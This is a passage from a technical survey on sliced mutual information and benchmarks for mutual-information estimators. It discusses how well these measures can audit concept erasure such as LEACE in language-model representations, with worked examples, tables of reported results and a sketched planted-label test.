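Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, defined the measure for two vectors X and Y as

SI(X;Y) = E[ I(θᵀX; φᵀY) ].

Here θ and φ are independent random directions, or vectors of length 1 with every orientation equally likely, and θᵀX is the coordinate of X along θ. A variable that is already a single number needs no projection, which covers a binary label coded as 0 and 1. Labels with more classes also stay whole. If each class has its own indicator variable, a random projection of the K indicators almost surely gives every class a different number, so the projection still identifies the class. For a concept label the definition therefore reduces to

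SI(X;Z) = E[ I(θᵀX; Z) ].

A researcher can estimate it in four steps:

1. Draw m random directions. To get one, draw d independent standard Gaussian numbers and divide the resulting vector by its length.
2. Compute the coordinate of every sampled vector along each direction.
3. For each direction, estimate the information between these coordinates and the labels with a one-dimensional method, such as Ross's estimator.
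4. Average the m estimates.

Goldfeld and Greenewald prove that the expected absolute error is at most

M/(2√m) + δ(n),

where M is an upper limit on the information in any one direction and δ(n) is the error of the one-dimensional estimator on n samples. The first term comes from using m directions instead of all of them. A quantity between 0 and M has a standard deviation of at most M/2, and averaging m independent draws divides that by √m. No direction can carry more than the label entropy, so M is at most 0.693 nats for gender, and 1,000 directions add at most 0.011 nats of error. Getting this below 0.001 nats takes about 120,000 directions, but no more data.

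*k-Sliced Mutual Information* (Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition from single directions to random k-dimensional subspaces. The average rises with k and reaches the full mutual information when k equals the full dimension d, because the projection is then a rotation. In the paper's independence tests on vectors that shared a two-dimensional signal, k = 2 generally worked best. A large k brings back the problem that slicing was supposed to avoid, which is estimating mutual information in many dimensions.

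*Max-Sliced Mutual Information* (2023) replaces the average with the information in the most informative k-dimensional projection. Finding that projection requires a search, which can overfit. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 vectors from a perfect erasure, half from each class, all standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions. By a standard result on random matrices, some direction in this sample will have variances that differ between the classes by a factor of about 3.3. Two Gaussians with that variance ratio would carry 0.07 nats about the label, although the true value is zero in every direction. The researcher therefore has to choose the direction on one set of examples and measure its information on another.

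### Zero only at independence, but not invariant

Sliced mutual information is zero exactly when X and Z are independent. If θᵀX has the same distribution in every class for every direction θ, then so does X, because a distribution is determined by its one-dimensional projections. Sliced mutual information never exceeds I(X;Z), by the data-processing inequality, because each projection is a function of X. A reliably positive value therefore proves that an erasure left some information about Z in X.

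Unlike mutual information, the sliced measure can increase when the vector is processed. Goldfeld and Greenewald give an example in which the vector has two independent standard Gaussian coordinates, X₁ and X₂, and Y = X₁. Most directions mix X₂ into the projection as noise. Multiplying X₂ by a factor a between 0 and 1 reduces this noise and raises the information in almost every direction. The average is ln((1 + a)/a), which rises from 0.69 nats at a = 1 to 2.40 nats at a = 0.1. The mutual information doesn't change, because the rescaling is invertible (it is infinite in both cases).

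Goldfeld and Greenewald treat this as an advantage because maximizing the measure can then find useful features. They drew pairs of handwritten digits, either both zeros or both ones, so that the two images shared at most 1 bit of information. After a random linear map to ten dimensions, the sliced information between the images was about 0.08 bits. When they trained the map to maximize the sliced information, the estimate rose to 0.68 bits. The same training on independent images gave 0.03 bits.

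This dependence on scale is a serious weakness when the measure is used to support a claim of erasure. PCA discards all the information about the label when the classes differ only along one coordinate with a very small variance (0.0001 in one class and 0.01 in the other). In the same example, the sliced information is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ nats by direct calculation, although the full vector carries at least 0.32 nats. Multiplying the informative coordinate by 100 raises the sliced information to about 0.002 nats. An eraser that divided the coordinate by 100 would therefore seem to remove nearly all the information while removing none. As with usable information, a low value does not guarantee that a later layer could extract little about the label.

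### What a slice shows in the equal-mean example

In the equal-mean example, both classes are Gaussian along any direction, with mean zero and variances 1 and 1.2. Each slice therefore carries 0.0021 nats, and so does the average over all slices. The whole vector carries 0.597 nats, nearly 300 times as much. Maximizing over slices instead of averaging also gives 0.0021 nats, because every direction is equally informative.

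Larger slices recover the information gradually:

| Dimensions in each projection | Information about the label (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 768 | 0.597 |

However, slicing works well here as a test of independence. With 5,000 vectors from each class, the log ratio of the two sample variances along any direction has a standard deviation of 0.028 around a true value of 0.182, so a single random direction is enough to show that the erasure failed. Ross's estimator on the full vectors gave −1.8 nats, which was clipped to zero.

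The size of sliced information is hard to interpret. The best classifier of the whole vector is right 96.3% of the time after the erasure, but someone who saw only the sliced information of 0.002 nats might reasonably call the erasure nearly perfect. *InfoNet* (2024) notes that sliced information, which it uses for high-dimensional data, is typically lower than mutual information. How much lower depends on how the information is arranged in the vector, which the researcher doesn't know after an erasure.

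Slicing can also fail as a test. In the exclusive-or pattern, the label can be determined only from the signs of three coordinates together, and a random direction gives each of those coordinates a weight of about 1/28. By direct calculation, the sliced information is about two billionths of a nat. The theory guarantees that this value is above zero, but detecting it would take billions of vectors. The direction that weights the three coordinates equally and ignores the others carries about 0.06 nats, so the maximized version would be far more sensitive if the search found that direction.

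### The curse of slicing

*Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) argues that sliced mutual information is a misleading measure of dependence even when the estimates are accurate. Its main example has two d-dimensional Gaussian vectors, X and Y. Each coordinate of X has correlation ρ with the matching coordinate of Y and is independent of all other coordinates. The mutual information is −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²), which grows with the dimension and goes to infinity as ρ approaches 1.

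By contrast, the sliced information stays below 3/(d − 1) nats even as ρ approaches 1 and X determines Y. In this limit, it is about 0.0007 nats for 768 dimensions. It is small because the correlation between θᵀX and φᵀY is ρ times θᵀφ, and θᵀφ is close to zero when θ and φ are independent random directions in a high-dimensional space, since such directions are almost perpendicular. Semenenko and colleagues describe as separate problems that the measure *saturates*, meaning that it stops responding as the dependence gets stronger, and that its ceiling falls roughly as 1/d.

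They checked this on four families of distributions, including uniform and skewed ones, for which the true mutual information is known. Each estimate used 10,000 samples, 128 pairs of random projections and the KSG estimator with one neighbor, and they repeated every setting ten times. The sliced information leveled off early in all four families, and the level it reached fell roughly as 1/d. Saturation persisted when they projected onto two or three dimensions, and even when the projection discarded only one dimension.

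Goldfeld and colleagues had already proved that for Gaussian vectors the sliced information typically decreases with dimension. They also found that the error from using a limited number of directions can shrink as the dimension grows, and called this a "blessing of dimensionality". Semenenko and colleagues reply that the error may shrink only because the sliced information is shrinking too.

Their third criticism is that the measure rewards *redundancy*, or the repetition of the same information across coordinates. To demonstrate this, they generated five-dimensional vectors whose coordinates were nearly identical and normalized them in two ways. Whitening made the coordinates uncorrelated, while standardization gave each one variance 1 but left them nearly identical. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and estimated how much information the noisy vector kept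 about the normalized one. For uniform inputs, the results in nats were:

| Measure | Whitened | Standardized |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 7.48 | 3.04 |
| Sliced, one dimension | 0.17 | 1.82 |
| Sliced, two dimensions | 0.96 | 2.46 |

Whitening more than doubles the estimated mutual information but cuts the one-dimensional sliced measure by a factor of ten. KSG probably underestimates the mutual information after whitening, so the real contrast is likely larger. Gaussian inputs gave almost the same estimates, but their exact mutual information after whitening is 11.5 nats, which is more than KSG can return from 10,000 samples.

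This tendency matters when the measure is a training objective. Semenenko and colleagues trained a network to compress each image of a handwritten digit into two numbers while keeping as much information as possible. The digits formed separate clusters when the objective was ordinary mutual information, but the representation collapsed within ten epochs when it was sliced mutual information.

### Which criticisms apply to a label

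The ceiling of 3/(d − 1) depends on projecting both variables. Semenenko and colleagues point out that every projection of X in their Gaussian example is equally informative about the whole of Y, and that the loss comes from pairing it with a mismatched projection of Y. If Y were not projected, each slice would carry −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats in any dimension, with no saturation. A concept label is not projected, so this ceiling doesn't apply. For example, if each class is concentrated tightly enough around its own point, almost every direction separates the classes, and the sliced information is close to H(Z) in 768 dimensions or 10,000.

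For a label, the measure can still decay with dimension, because a random direction is unlikely to line up with the few directions that carry the signal. Suppose two balanced classes have variance 1 in every coordinate and differ only in the first coordinate, where their means are −3 and 3. The full vector carries about 0.69 nats about the label, while the average slice carries 0.006. This average falls roughly as 1/d as uninformative coordinates increase the dimension d.

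After linear erasure, sliced information decays faster with dimension. The class means are equal, so the classes can differ within a slice only in variance or higher moments. If the first coordinate has variance 1 in one class and 9 in the other, and all other coordinates have variance 1 in both, the full vector carries 0.19 nats about the class. The average slice carries only 0.00002 nats, and doubling the dimension divides that by about four. Comparing sliced information before and after LEACE can exaggerate how much the eraser removed, because the remaining information is harder to detect in a random slice.

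The measure can also miss growing dependence on a label. In the equal-mean example, increasing the dimension from 100 to 768 raises the mutual information from 0.17 to 0.597 nats, but the sliced information stays at 0.002. It is therefore risky to use sliced information to compare layers of different widths.

The preference for redundancy carries over in full, because it concerns how information is arranged within X. In the example with variances 1 and 9, replacing all the other coordinates with copies of the first would leave X with 0.19 nats of information about the label. The sliced information would rise from 0.00002 to 0.19 nats, because every projection would be a multiple of the first coordinate.

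### A separate quantity

Goldfeld and Greenewald anticipated part of this criticism in 2021, when they warned that the gap between sliced and ordinary mutual information may be unlimited and that the sliced measure "should not be treated as a proxy" for ordinary mutual information. They proposed it as a different measure of dependence, with its own uses and much better estimation guarantees. Semenenko and colleagues agree that it is a distinct quantity, but object that it can fall when dependence increases, which is a problem for any measure of dependence. They acknowledge that their exact formulas cover only Gaussian variables and that their benchmarks lack complex data such as images.

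The defense is fair for independence tests and feature extraction, but if sliced information isn't a proxy for I(X';Z), a small value can't certify an erasure, which is the use that matters most here. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) comes close to this use by proposing sliced information as the basis for a relaxed definition of privacy. Semenenko and colleagues object that estimates of sliced information can be statistically indistinguishable from zero in high dimensions. Even an exact value would guarantee little protection against an observer who sees the whole vector, as the equal-mean example shows.

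### Removing sensitive attributes

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Infomin Learning*, use slicing to train networks whose representations are useful for one task but uninformative about a sensitive attribute. They replace the usual adversary, a second network trained to predict the attribute, with a sliced measure that they can compute directly. Adversarial training is slow, and it fails if the adversary is weak.

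Their measure isn't an average of mutual information. It is a maximal correlation,

sup ρ( h(θᵀX'), g(φᵀZ) ),

where ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient and the supremum is over all directions θ and φ and all functions h and g of one variable. Like sliced mutual information, it is zero exactly when X' and Z are independent. They approximate it as follows:

1. Draw 200 random directions for the representation and 200 for the attribute.
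2. Pass each projection through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and compute its powers up to the third.
3. Find the weighted sum of all the representation's powers and the weighted sum of all the attribute's powers that correlate most strongly with each other. This is canonical correlation analysis, which has an exact solution.
4. Update the network to reduce this correlation, then repeat with new directions.

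Combining the slices in the third step makes a large difference. In the equal-mean example, the best function of a single slice has a correlation of only about 0.06 with the label. The sum of the squares of 200 slices, without the tanh, would have a correlation of about 0.6.

To test the results, Chen and colleagues trained two neural networks to find the functions of the representation and the attribute with the highest correlation. On US census data, the attribute was the proportion of women in an area. On the UCI Adult data set, it was a person's race. Two further experiments removed the shape from simple drawings and the expression from photographs of faces. The correlations that remained were:

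| Attribute | No removal | Slicing | Best adversarial method | Variational CLUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of women | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Race | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Shape | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Facial expression | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Classifiers trained on the sliced representations did no better than chance on shape and scored 51% on expression, where chance was 50%. On the census data, the representation remained as useful for predicting child poverty as before. Chen and colleagues gave the competing methods about the same computing time as their own, so the comparison mainly concerns efficiency. The adversaries might have done better with more time.

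A correlation of 0.07 would be a strong result if it were the true maximum over all functions of the vector. For a binary label such as facial expression, the mutual information is at most ln(1 + r²), where r is that maximum, so no more than 0.005 nats would remain. But the networks that Chen and colleagues trained may have missed the best functions, so the reported correlations are only lower bounds on r and don't give an upper limit on the mutual information. The slicing objective is a sensible way to train an eraser, but its success still has to be checked with stronger probes.

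### Scores for individual examples

Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, apply slicing to the hidden states of language models. They want to know early in training which examples a model will memorize, so that developers can protect private data in time. Their score, *pointwise sliced mutual information*, measures how well one vector x fits its label z:

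PSMI(x,z) = E[ ln ( p(θᵀx | z) / p(θᵀx) ) ],

with the average taken over random directions θ. Averaging this score over all examples gives the sliced mutual information. A low or negative score means that the label is surprising given the vector, and a model is more likely to memorize examples that it can't explain by a general pattern.

Dentan and colleagues fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma) on multiple-choice and ethics questions. They paused training once the median loss had fallen by 95% and took the last token's hidden state from each example. They estimated the score by fitting a Gaussian to each class along each direction. They then finished training and identified the memorized examples with a membership inference attack that used 100 additional models.

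For Gemma on the MMLU question set, the score predicted memorization with an AUROC of 0.776. The model's loss on each example did almost as well, at 0.772. Unlike the loss, the sliced score has a ready-made threshold at zero. Across five combinations of model and data set, a score of zero or less flagged an average of 65.8% of the memorized examples and 23.3% of the others.

The justification for the threshold is a theorem about two Gaussian classes mixed with randomly labeled outliers. The average score is zero for outliers and positive for the other points. The theorem assumes that the class means differ, and linear erasure removes that difference, so the theorem doesn't cover linearly erased vectors.

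The score can still work on such vectors. In the equal-mean example, subtracting a vector's score for the first class from its score for the second gives

(‖x‖²/12 − 70.01)/768,

which is the exact log-odds of the second class divided by the number of dimensions. Choosing the class with the higher score is therefore the best possible classifier. Each slice contains very little information, but averaging the evidence from all slices for the same vector recovers the squared length. The sliced mutual information of 0.002 nats misses this because it scores each slice separately and never combines them. A researcher who has already computed the slices can use these scores as a probe and test it on held-out examples, which gives a far higher lower bound.

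The estimate depends on fitting the right distribution to each slice. In the exclusive-or pattern, both classes have mean zero and variance 1 along every direction, so the Gaussian fits that Dentan and colleagues used would give every example a score of zero.

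## Testing estimators on data with known mutual information

Researchers test estimators on data whose mutual information they already know. These tests have become much more realistic, but most pair two continuous variables that share a lot of information. In an audit of concept erasure, the label is discrete, so the mutual information is at most ln K nats for K classes, and an eraser has already removed the most obvious signal from the representations.

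### Building data with a known answer

The oldest test uses correlated Gaussians. Two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have a mutual information of −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats, or 0.51 nats when ρ = 0.8. For several independent pairs, the total is the sum of the pairs' mutual information. The test is easy because the correlations alone determine the mutual information.

Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, make the test harder by applying an invertible map to each variable, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. One of their maps is a spiral that rotates each two-dimensional vector by an angle proportional to its squared length. Before the rotation, the vector's first coordinate has a correlation of 0.8 with the other variable, which gives a mutual information of 0.51 nats. This true value stays the same however tightly the spiral winds, but with 10,000 samples,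 the estimates generally got worse as the spiral tightened, especially those based on linear correlation.

Foresti and colleagues train neural networks to bend Gaussian data into shapes such as interlocking half-moons or an S-shaped ribbon. When the true mutual information was 1 nat, InfoNCE's average error was 0.02 nats on plain Gaussians and 0.56 nats on the ribbon. Another method turns a few random numbers into a small picture of a rectangle or a blurred spot. The numbers can be recovered from the picture, so the mutual information between two pictures is exactly that between the numbers used to draw them.

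### Pairing real data by class

Nobody knows the distribution of real images and texts, but Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, use *same-class sampling* to construct pairs with known mutual information. They pick a class at random and then draw two examples from it independently. If each example determines its class, the mutual information between the two equals the class entropy, which is 2.30 nats for ten equally common digits. They apply the method to images of digits and to BERT vectors of film reviews.

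Making the true mutual information smaller requires adding noise. Lee and Rhee use a binary symmetric channel, which flips a binary label with a fixed probability. For more than two classes, one can replace the second example's class with a random one some of the time. With ten classes, doing this 56% of the time lowers the true value from 2.30 to 0.50 nats.

The method assumes that the two examples share nothing except the class, and that each example could belong to only one class. The second condition often fails. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the best guess of any example's class has a 10% chance of being wrong. The best guesses for the two members of a pair then agree only 82% of the time. The pair therefore shares 0.22 nats, but the benchmark gives the true value as 0.69, so a perfect estimator would appear to be off by 0.47 nats.

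Abdelaleem and colleagues met this problem with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Their estimates leveled off far below the theoretical 6.6 bits (4.6 nats), which they attribute to similarity between the classes. This happened even when a pretrained network had already extracted the features, so more data for the estimator would not have closed the gap.

Same-class sampling can't provide the true mutual information for erased vectors. Pairing them by gender would give a known value of H(Z) only if every vector still determined the gender, which would mean the erasure had removed nothing.

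### Consistency tests

Some tests don't require knowing the true mutual information. In 2020, Song and Ermon proposed *consistency tests*, which check whether estimates satisfy properties that mutual information must have. As Foresti and colleagues describe them, one starts with real data, makes a corrupted copy, and then corrupts that copy further. By the data-processing inequality, the original can't share more information with the second copy than with the first. If the estimate for the second copy is higher, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

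The same idea gives several checks for a representation and a label:

- adding noise to the vectors must not raise the estimate;
- rotating the vectors must not change it;
- joining two independent examples into one long vector, with both labels, must double it;
- shuffling the labels must bring it to zero.

These checks can detect a bad estimator, but passing them doesn't show that an estimator is good. A program that always returns zero passes all four, and one that always returns the label entropy fails only the last. In the equal-mean example, Ross's estimator with negative values clipped behaves much like the program that always returns zero.

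### Large amounts of information

Recent estimators based on generative models do best when the true mutual information is large. MINDE trains a network to remove noise from one variable, with and without access to the other, and measures how much its outputs differ between the two cases. *InfoBridge* (Kholkin, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) instead learns random paths from one variable to the other, for both real and shuffled pairs.

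Foresti and colleagues compared estimators on correlated Gaussians with 100,000 training samples, adding 2 nats of information with each dimension. The average estimates in nats were:

| Dimensions per variable | True value | KSG | InfoNCE | MINE | MINDE (conditional version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.38 | 5.95 | 6.66 | 7.81 |
| 16 | 32 | 8.14 | 6.24 | 9.81 | 31.00 |
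| 64 | 128 | 4.95 | 6.24 | 9.51 | 99.58 |

MINDE was the only one of these four estimators to track the true mutual information, but its accuracy depended on the distribution. In 64 dimensions, its estimate fell from 100 to 50 nats after a transformation that made every coordinate uniform without changing the mutual information. It also needs a lot of data. In four dimensions, where the true value was 8 nats, it returned 360 nats from 100 samples, 29 from 1,000 and 8.1 from 10,000.

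Kholkin and colleagues report better results for InfoBridge on similar data, with 20 to 160 dimensions, true values from 10 to 80 nats, and also 100,000 training samples. InfoBridge gave the most accurate estimates, while MINE and InfoNCE failed to capture the large values. On synthetic pictures of rectangles and spots, InfoBridge's average error was 0.38 nats, compared with 0.56 for the conditional version of MINDE, 0.92 for MINE and 1.44 for InfoNCE. An error of 0.38 nats may be acceptable when estimating mutual information between two images, but it is more than half the entropy of a gender label.

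Far fewer samples can be enough if the shared information has a simple structure. Abdelaleem and colleagues drew ten pairs of correlated Gaussian numbers that shared 4 bits (2.8 nats) and used a fixed random network to turn each side into a vector of 500 numbers. InfoNCE came close to the true value with 256 samples, and several other neural estimators also did well with a few hundred. When the pairs shared 8 bits, InfoNCE leveled off near 7 bits, the logarithm of its batch size of 128. SMILE, which limits the size of MINE's critic scores, gave estimates that were far too high in large samples, but a version that also restricts how precisely the critic can encode each vector remained accurate.

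The low underlying dimension mattered more than the number of samples. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 underlying dimensions, InfoNCE recovered only part of them from about 100,000 samples. With 500 underlying dimensions, each pair carried 0.008 bits and the estimates were far too low. Below a threshold sample size, they were close to zero. Abdelaleem and colleagues conclude from an analysis of linear models that the number of samples required grows as the square of the underlying dimension, divided by the mutual information. If that rule holds for erased vectors, detecting 0.02 nats takes about 140 times as many samples as detecting 4 bits with the same number of underlying dimensions.

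The equal-mean example shows how hard it is to apply this rule to an unfamiliar representation. A critic that finds the squared length needs only one dimension, but counting coordinates gives an underlying dimension of 768, which looks like the hopeless case.

Their method also includes a step that would be risky in an audit. During training, they track the estimate on held-out data, stop where it peaks, and report the estimate on the *training* data at that point. This corrects a downward bias, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, because the critic has already fitted the training data. They check the result on smaller subsets, as Holmes and Nemenman do for KSG, and also extrapolate to unlimited data. If the estimates don't follow a straight line, they advise reporting failure.

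### Small amounts of information

The most relevant published results for a concept label are those with true values between 0 and 2.3 nats. Foresti and colleagues obtained these by pairing images from ten classes. In one test, they first reduced CIFAR-10 photographs to 16 numbers with a trained network. In another, they used 50,000 pairs of unprocessed images of digits, with 784 pixels each. The average errors in nats were:

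| Estimator | 16 numbers, true value 0 | 16 numbers, true value 0.5 | Digit images, true value 0 | Digit images, true value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.00 | 0.00 | too slow | too slow |
| InfoNCE | 0.00 | 0.01 | too slow | too slow |
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| NWJ | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| MINDE (conditional version) | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| MINDE (joint version) | 4.06 | 4.10 | unstable | unstable |
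| Weighted nearest neighbors | 0.00 | 0.50 | too slow | too slow |

On the 16 numbers, the old nearest-neighbor method KSG was the most accurate, and the generative methods were the least accurate of those that responded at all. When the network's output had 512 numbers, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE still had errors of at most 0.05 nats, but KSG was too slow and both versions of MINDE became unstable. On whole CIFAR-10 photographs, the neural lower bounds failed completely. Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every setting and recommend compressing the data first, even when using neural methods.

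That advice is harder to follow after erasure. Compression helped here because the class was still easy to predict from the 16 numbers, but an eraser removes the parts of the signal that a compressing network would find first.

On protein data, a different estimator, InfoBridge, was the most accurate. Kholkin and colleagues used same-class sampling on vectors of 1,024 numbers that a language model had computed for human and plant proteins. With 20,641 training pairs, InfoBridge had an average error of 0.04 nats, while the conditional version of MINDE greatly overestimated, with an average error of 9.29 nats. They reported that no other method they tested was consistently accurate. Because of the size and type of its vectors, this is the closest published test to an audit of a language model, but it still pairs two vectors and assumes that each one determines its class.

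Foresti and colleagues also tested the estimators on a truly discrete label, the interval containing a number drawn from a Gaussian. With a true mutual information of 1 nat and 10,000 samples, KSG, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE were all off by 0.02 or 0.03 nats. The conditional version of MINDE was off by 0.12 nats and the joint version by 1.85. The data were low-dimensional, and a label determined by the number itself is easy to learn in such data.

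### Success at a true value of zero

An estimator used to judge erasures should return zero when the true mutual information is zero. Five of the seven estimators in the table have an error of 0.00 in that case, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because an estimator that always returns zero would get the same score. The weighted nearest-neighbor method, one of the five, evidently did return zero every time, since its error at every other true value equals that value.

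NWJ failed in a more realistic way on the digit images. Its estimate was exactly right when the true mutual information was zero, but off by 0.41 nats when the true value was 0.5 nats. Because NWJ is a lower bound, the estimate was presumably about 0.09 nats. An auditor who saw that might well conclude that an erasure had nearly succeeded.

MINDE, by contrast, overestimates mutual information when the true value is zero. Its estimate is an average of squared differences between two predictions, one that uses the label and one that doesn't. If the label is independent of the vector, the best predictions are identical, so any difference comes from the network's errors, and squaring means these errors can only raise the estimate. That explains the 0.06 and 0.07 nats in the table, about a tenth of the entropy of a binary label. InfoBridge's estimate has the same form, and Kholkin and colleagues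 call it unbiased only on the assumption that the network learns its task perfectly.

Despite this upward error, neither method gives an upper bound. If the network learns an output that doesn't depend on the label, the estimate is zero, as it is for variational CLUB when the probe fails.

### Planting a label in real representations

A better test for an audit would use real representations, a discrete label and a real eraser, with the true mutual information still known. One way to do this is to replace the real label with an artificial one. The design below is a sketch, not a published benchmark.

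The simplest version starts with any yes-or-no question about the vector that has equally common answers. The label is the answer, flipped with probability ε. Since the vector determines the answer, all the remaining uncertainty comes from the flips, so

I(X;Z) = ln 2 − h(ε),

with h as in Fano's inequality. This holds for every distribution of vectors. Flipping 10% of the answers gives 0.368 nats, 30% gives 0.082 and 40% gives 0.020. At 50%, the label is a coin toss and the mutual information is zero.

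The difficulty comes with the eraser, which may merge vectors that had different answers. After that, the true value depends on how common each of the merged vectors was, which nobody knows for real data. For LEACE, a more careful construction avoids the problem:

1. Collect a large pool of real vectors and rescale them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Pick one coordinate, u, and shuffle its values across the pool. It is then independent of all the others.
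3. Choose a nonlinear feature of the other coordinates, such as whether their squared length is above the median. Subtract the best linear prediction of this feature from those coordinates, and scale the remainder, r, to lie between −1 and 1.
4. Give each vector the label 1 with probability ½ + 0.3s + 0.1r, where s is 1 if u is above its median and −1 if it is below.
5. Apply LEACE, run the estimators on the result, and compare them with the true value.

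The planted label has a linear signal, s, for LEACE to remove, and a nonlinear one, r, that it should leave alone. The label covaries only with u, because step 3 removed every covariance between r and the other coordinates. LEACE therefore removes u and nothing else. Since u is independent of the rest, s averages to zero once u is gone, and the probability of label 1 given the erased vector is exactly ½ + 0.1r. The true value is then

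I(X';Z) = ln 2 − E[h(½ + 0.1r)],

which is a simple average over the pool. If r were 1 for half the vectors and −1 for the others, the mutual information would be 0.225 nats before erasure and 0.020 after it. A real remainder takes values in between, so the figure after erasure would be lower, but the calculation is the same.

Shuffling u makes the vectors slightly less realistic, in one dimension out of 768. The eraser has to use the exact label probabilities to find the direction it removes. If it uses a sample of labels instead, as it would in practice, the direction is slightly off, a little of the linear signal remains, and the computed value is only approximate.

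For other erasers, how much we can know about the true value depends on what they do:

| Eraser | True value after erasure |
|---|---|
| Invertible map | The planted value, unchanged |
| LEACE, with the construction above | Known exactly |
| Any other eraser that doesn't use the label | At most the planted value |
| Eraser that uses the label | Unknown, and possibly above the planted value |

The third row gives the tester an upper bound that samples alone can't. If the planted value is 0.082 nats, any estimate of 0.2 nats after erasure is wrong. To find the true value for a wider range of affine erasers, a tester can replace the real vectors with draws from Gaussian mixtures fitted to them. An affine eraser turns one Gaussian mixture into another, so the densities remain known and simulation can give the mutual information to any desired accuracy.

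When labels are assigned by coin toss, the true mutual information is zero. Repeating the test with many sets of these labels shows how often an estimator reports information that isn't there. The last row of the table also applies here, because methods such as QLEACE can encode even coin-toss labels in the vectors.

The planted signals should be the same size as those an audit needs to detect. With 10,000 test examples and a planted signal of 0.020 nats, the best possible probe's accuracy could certify 0.014 nats through Fano's inequality, while the cross-entropy certificate would not detect the signal.

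The tester should also vary the nonlinear feature while keeping the planted mutual information fixed. Squared length, the product of two coordinates and the exclusive-or of three coordinates' signs can all carry the same 0.020 nats, but a quadratic probe can't detect the exclusive-or feature if the coordinates are independent and Gaussian. An estimator's score on one feature is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on others, including whatever features still carry information after a real eraser is applied, which may differ from all the planted ones.
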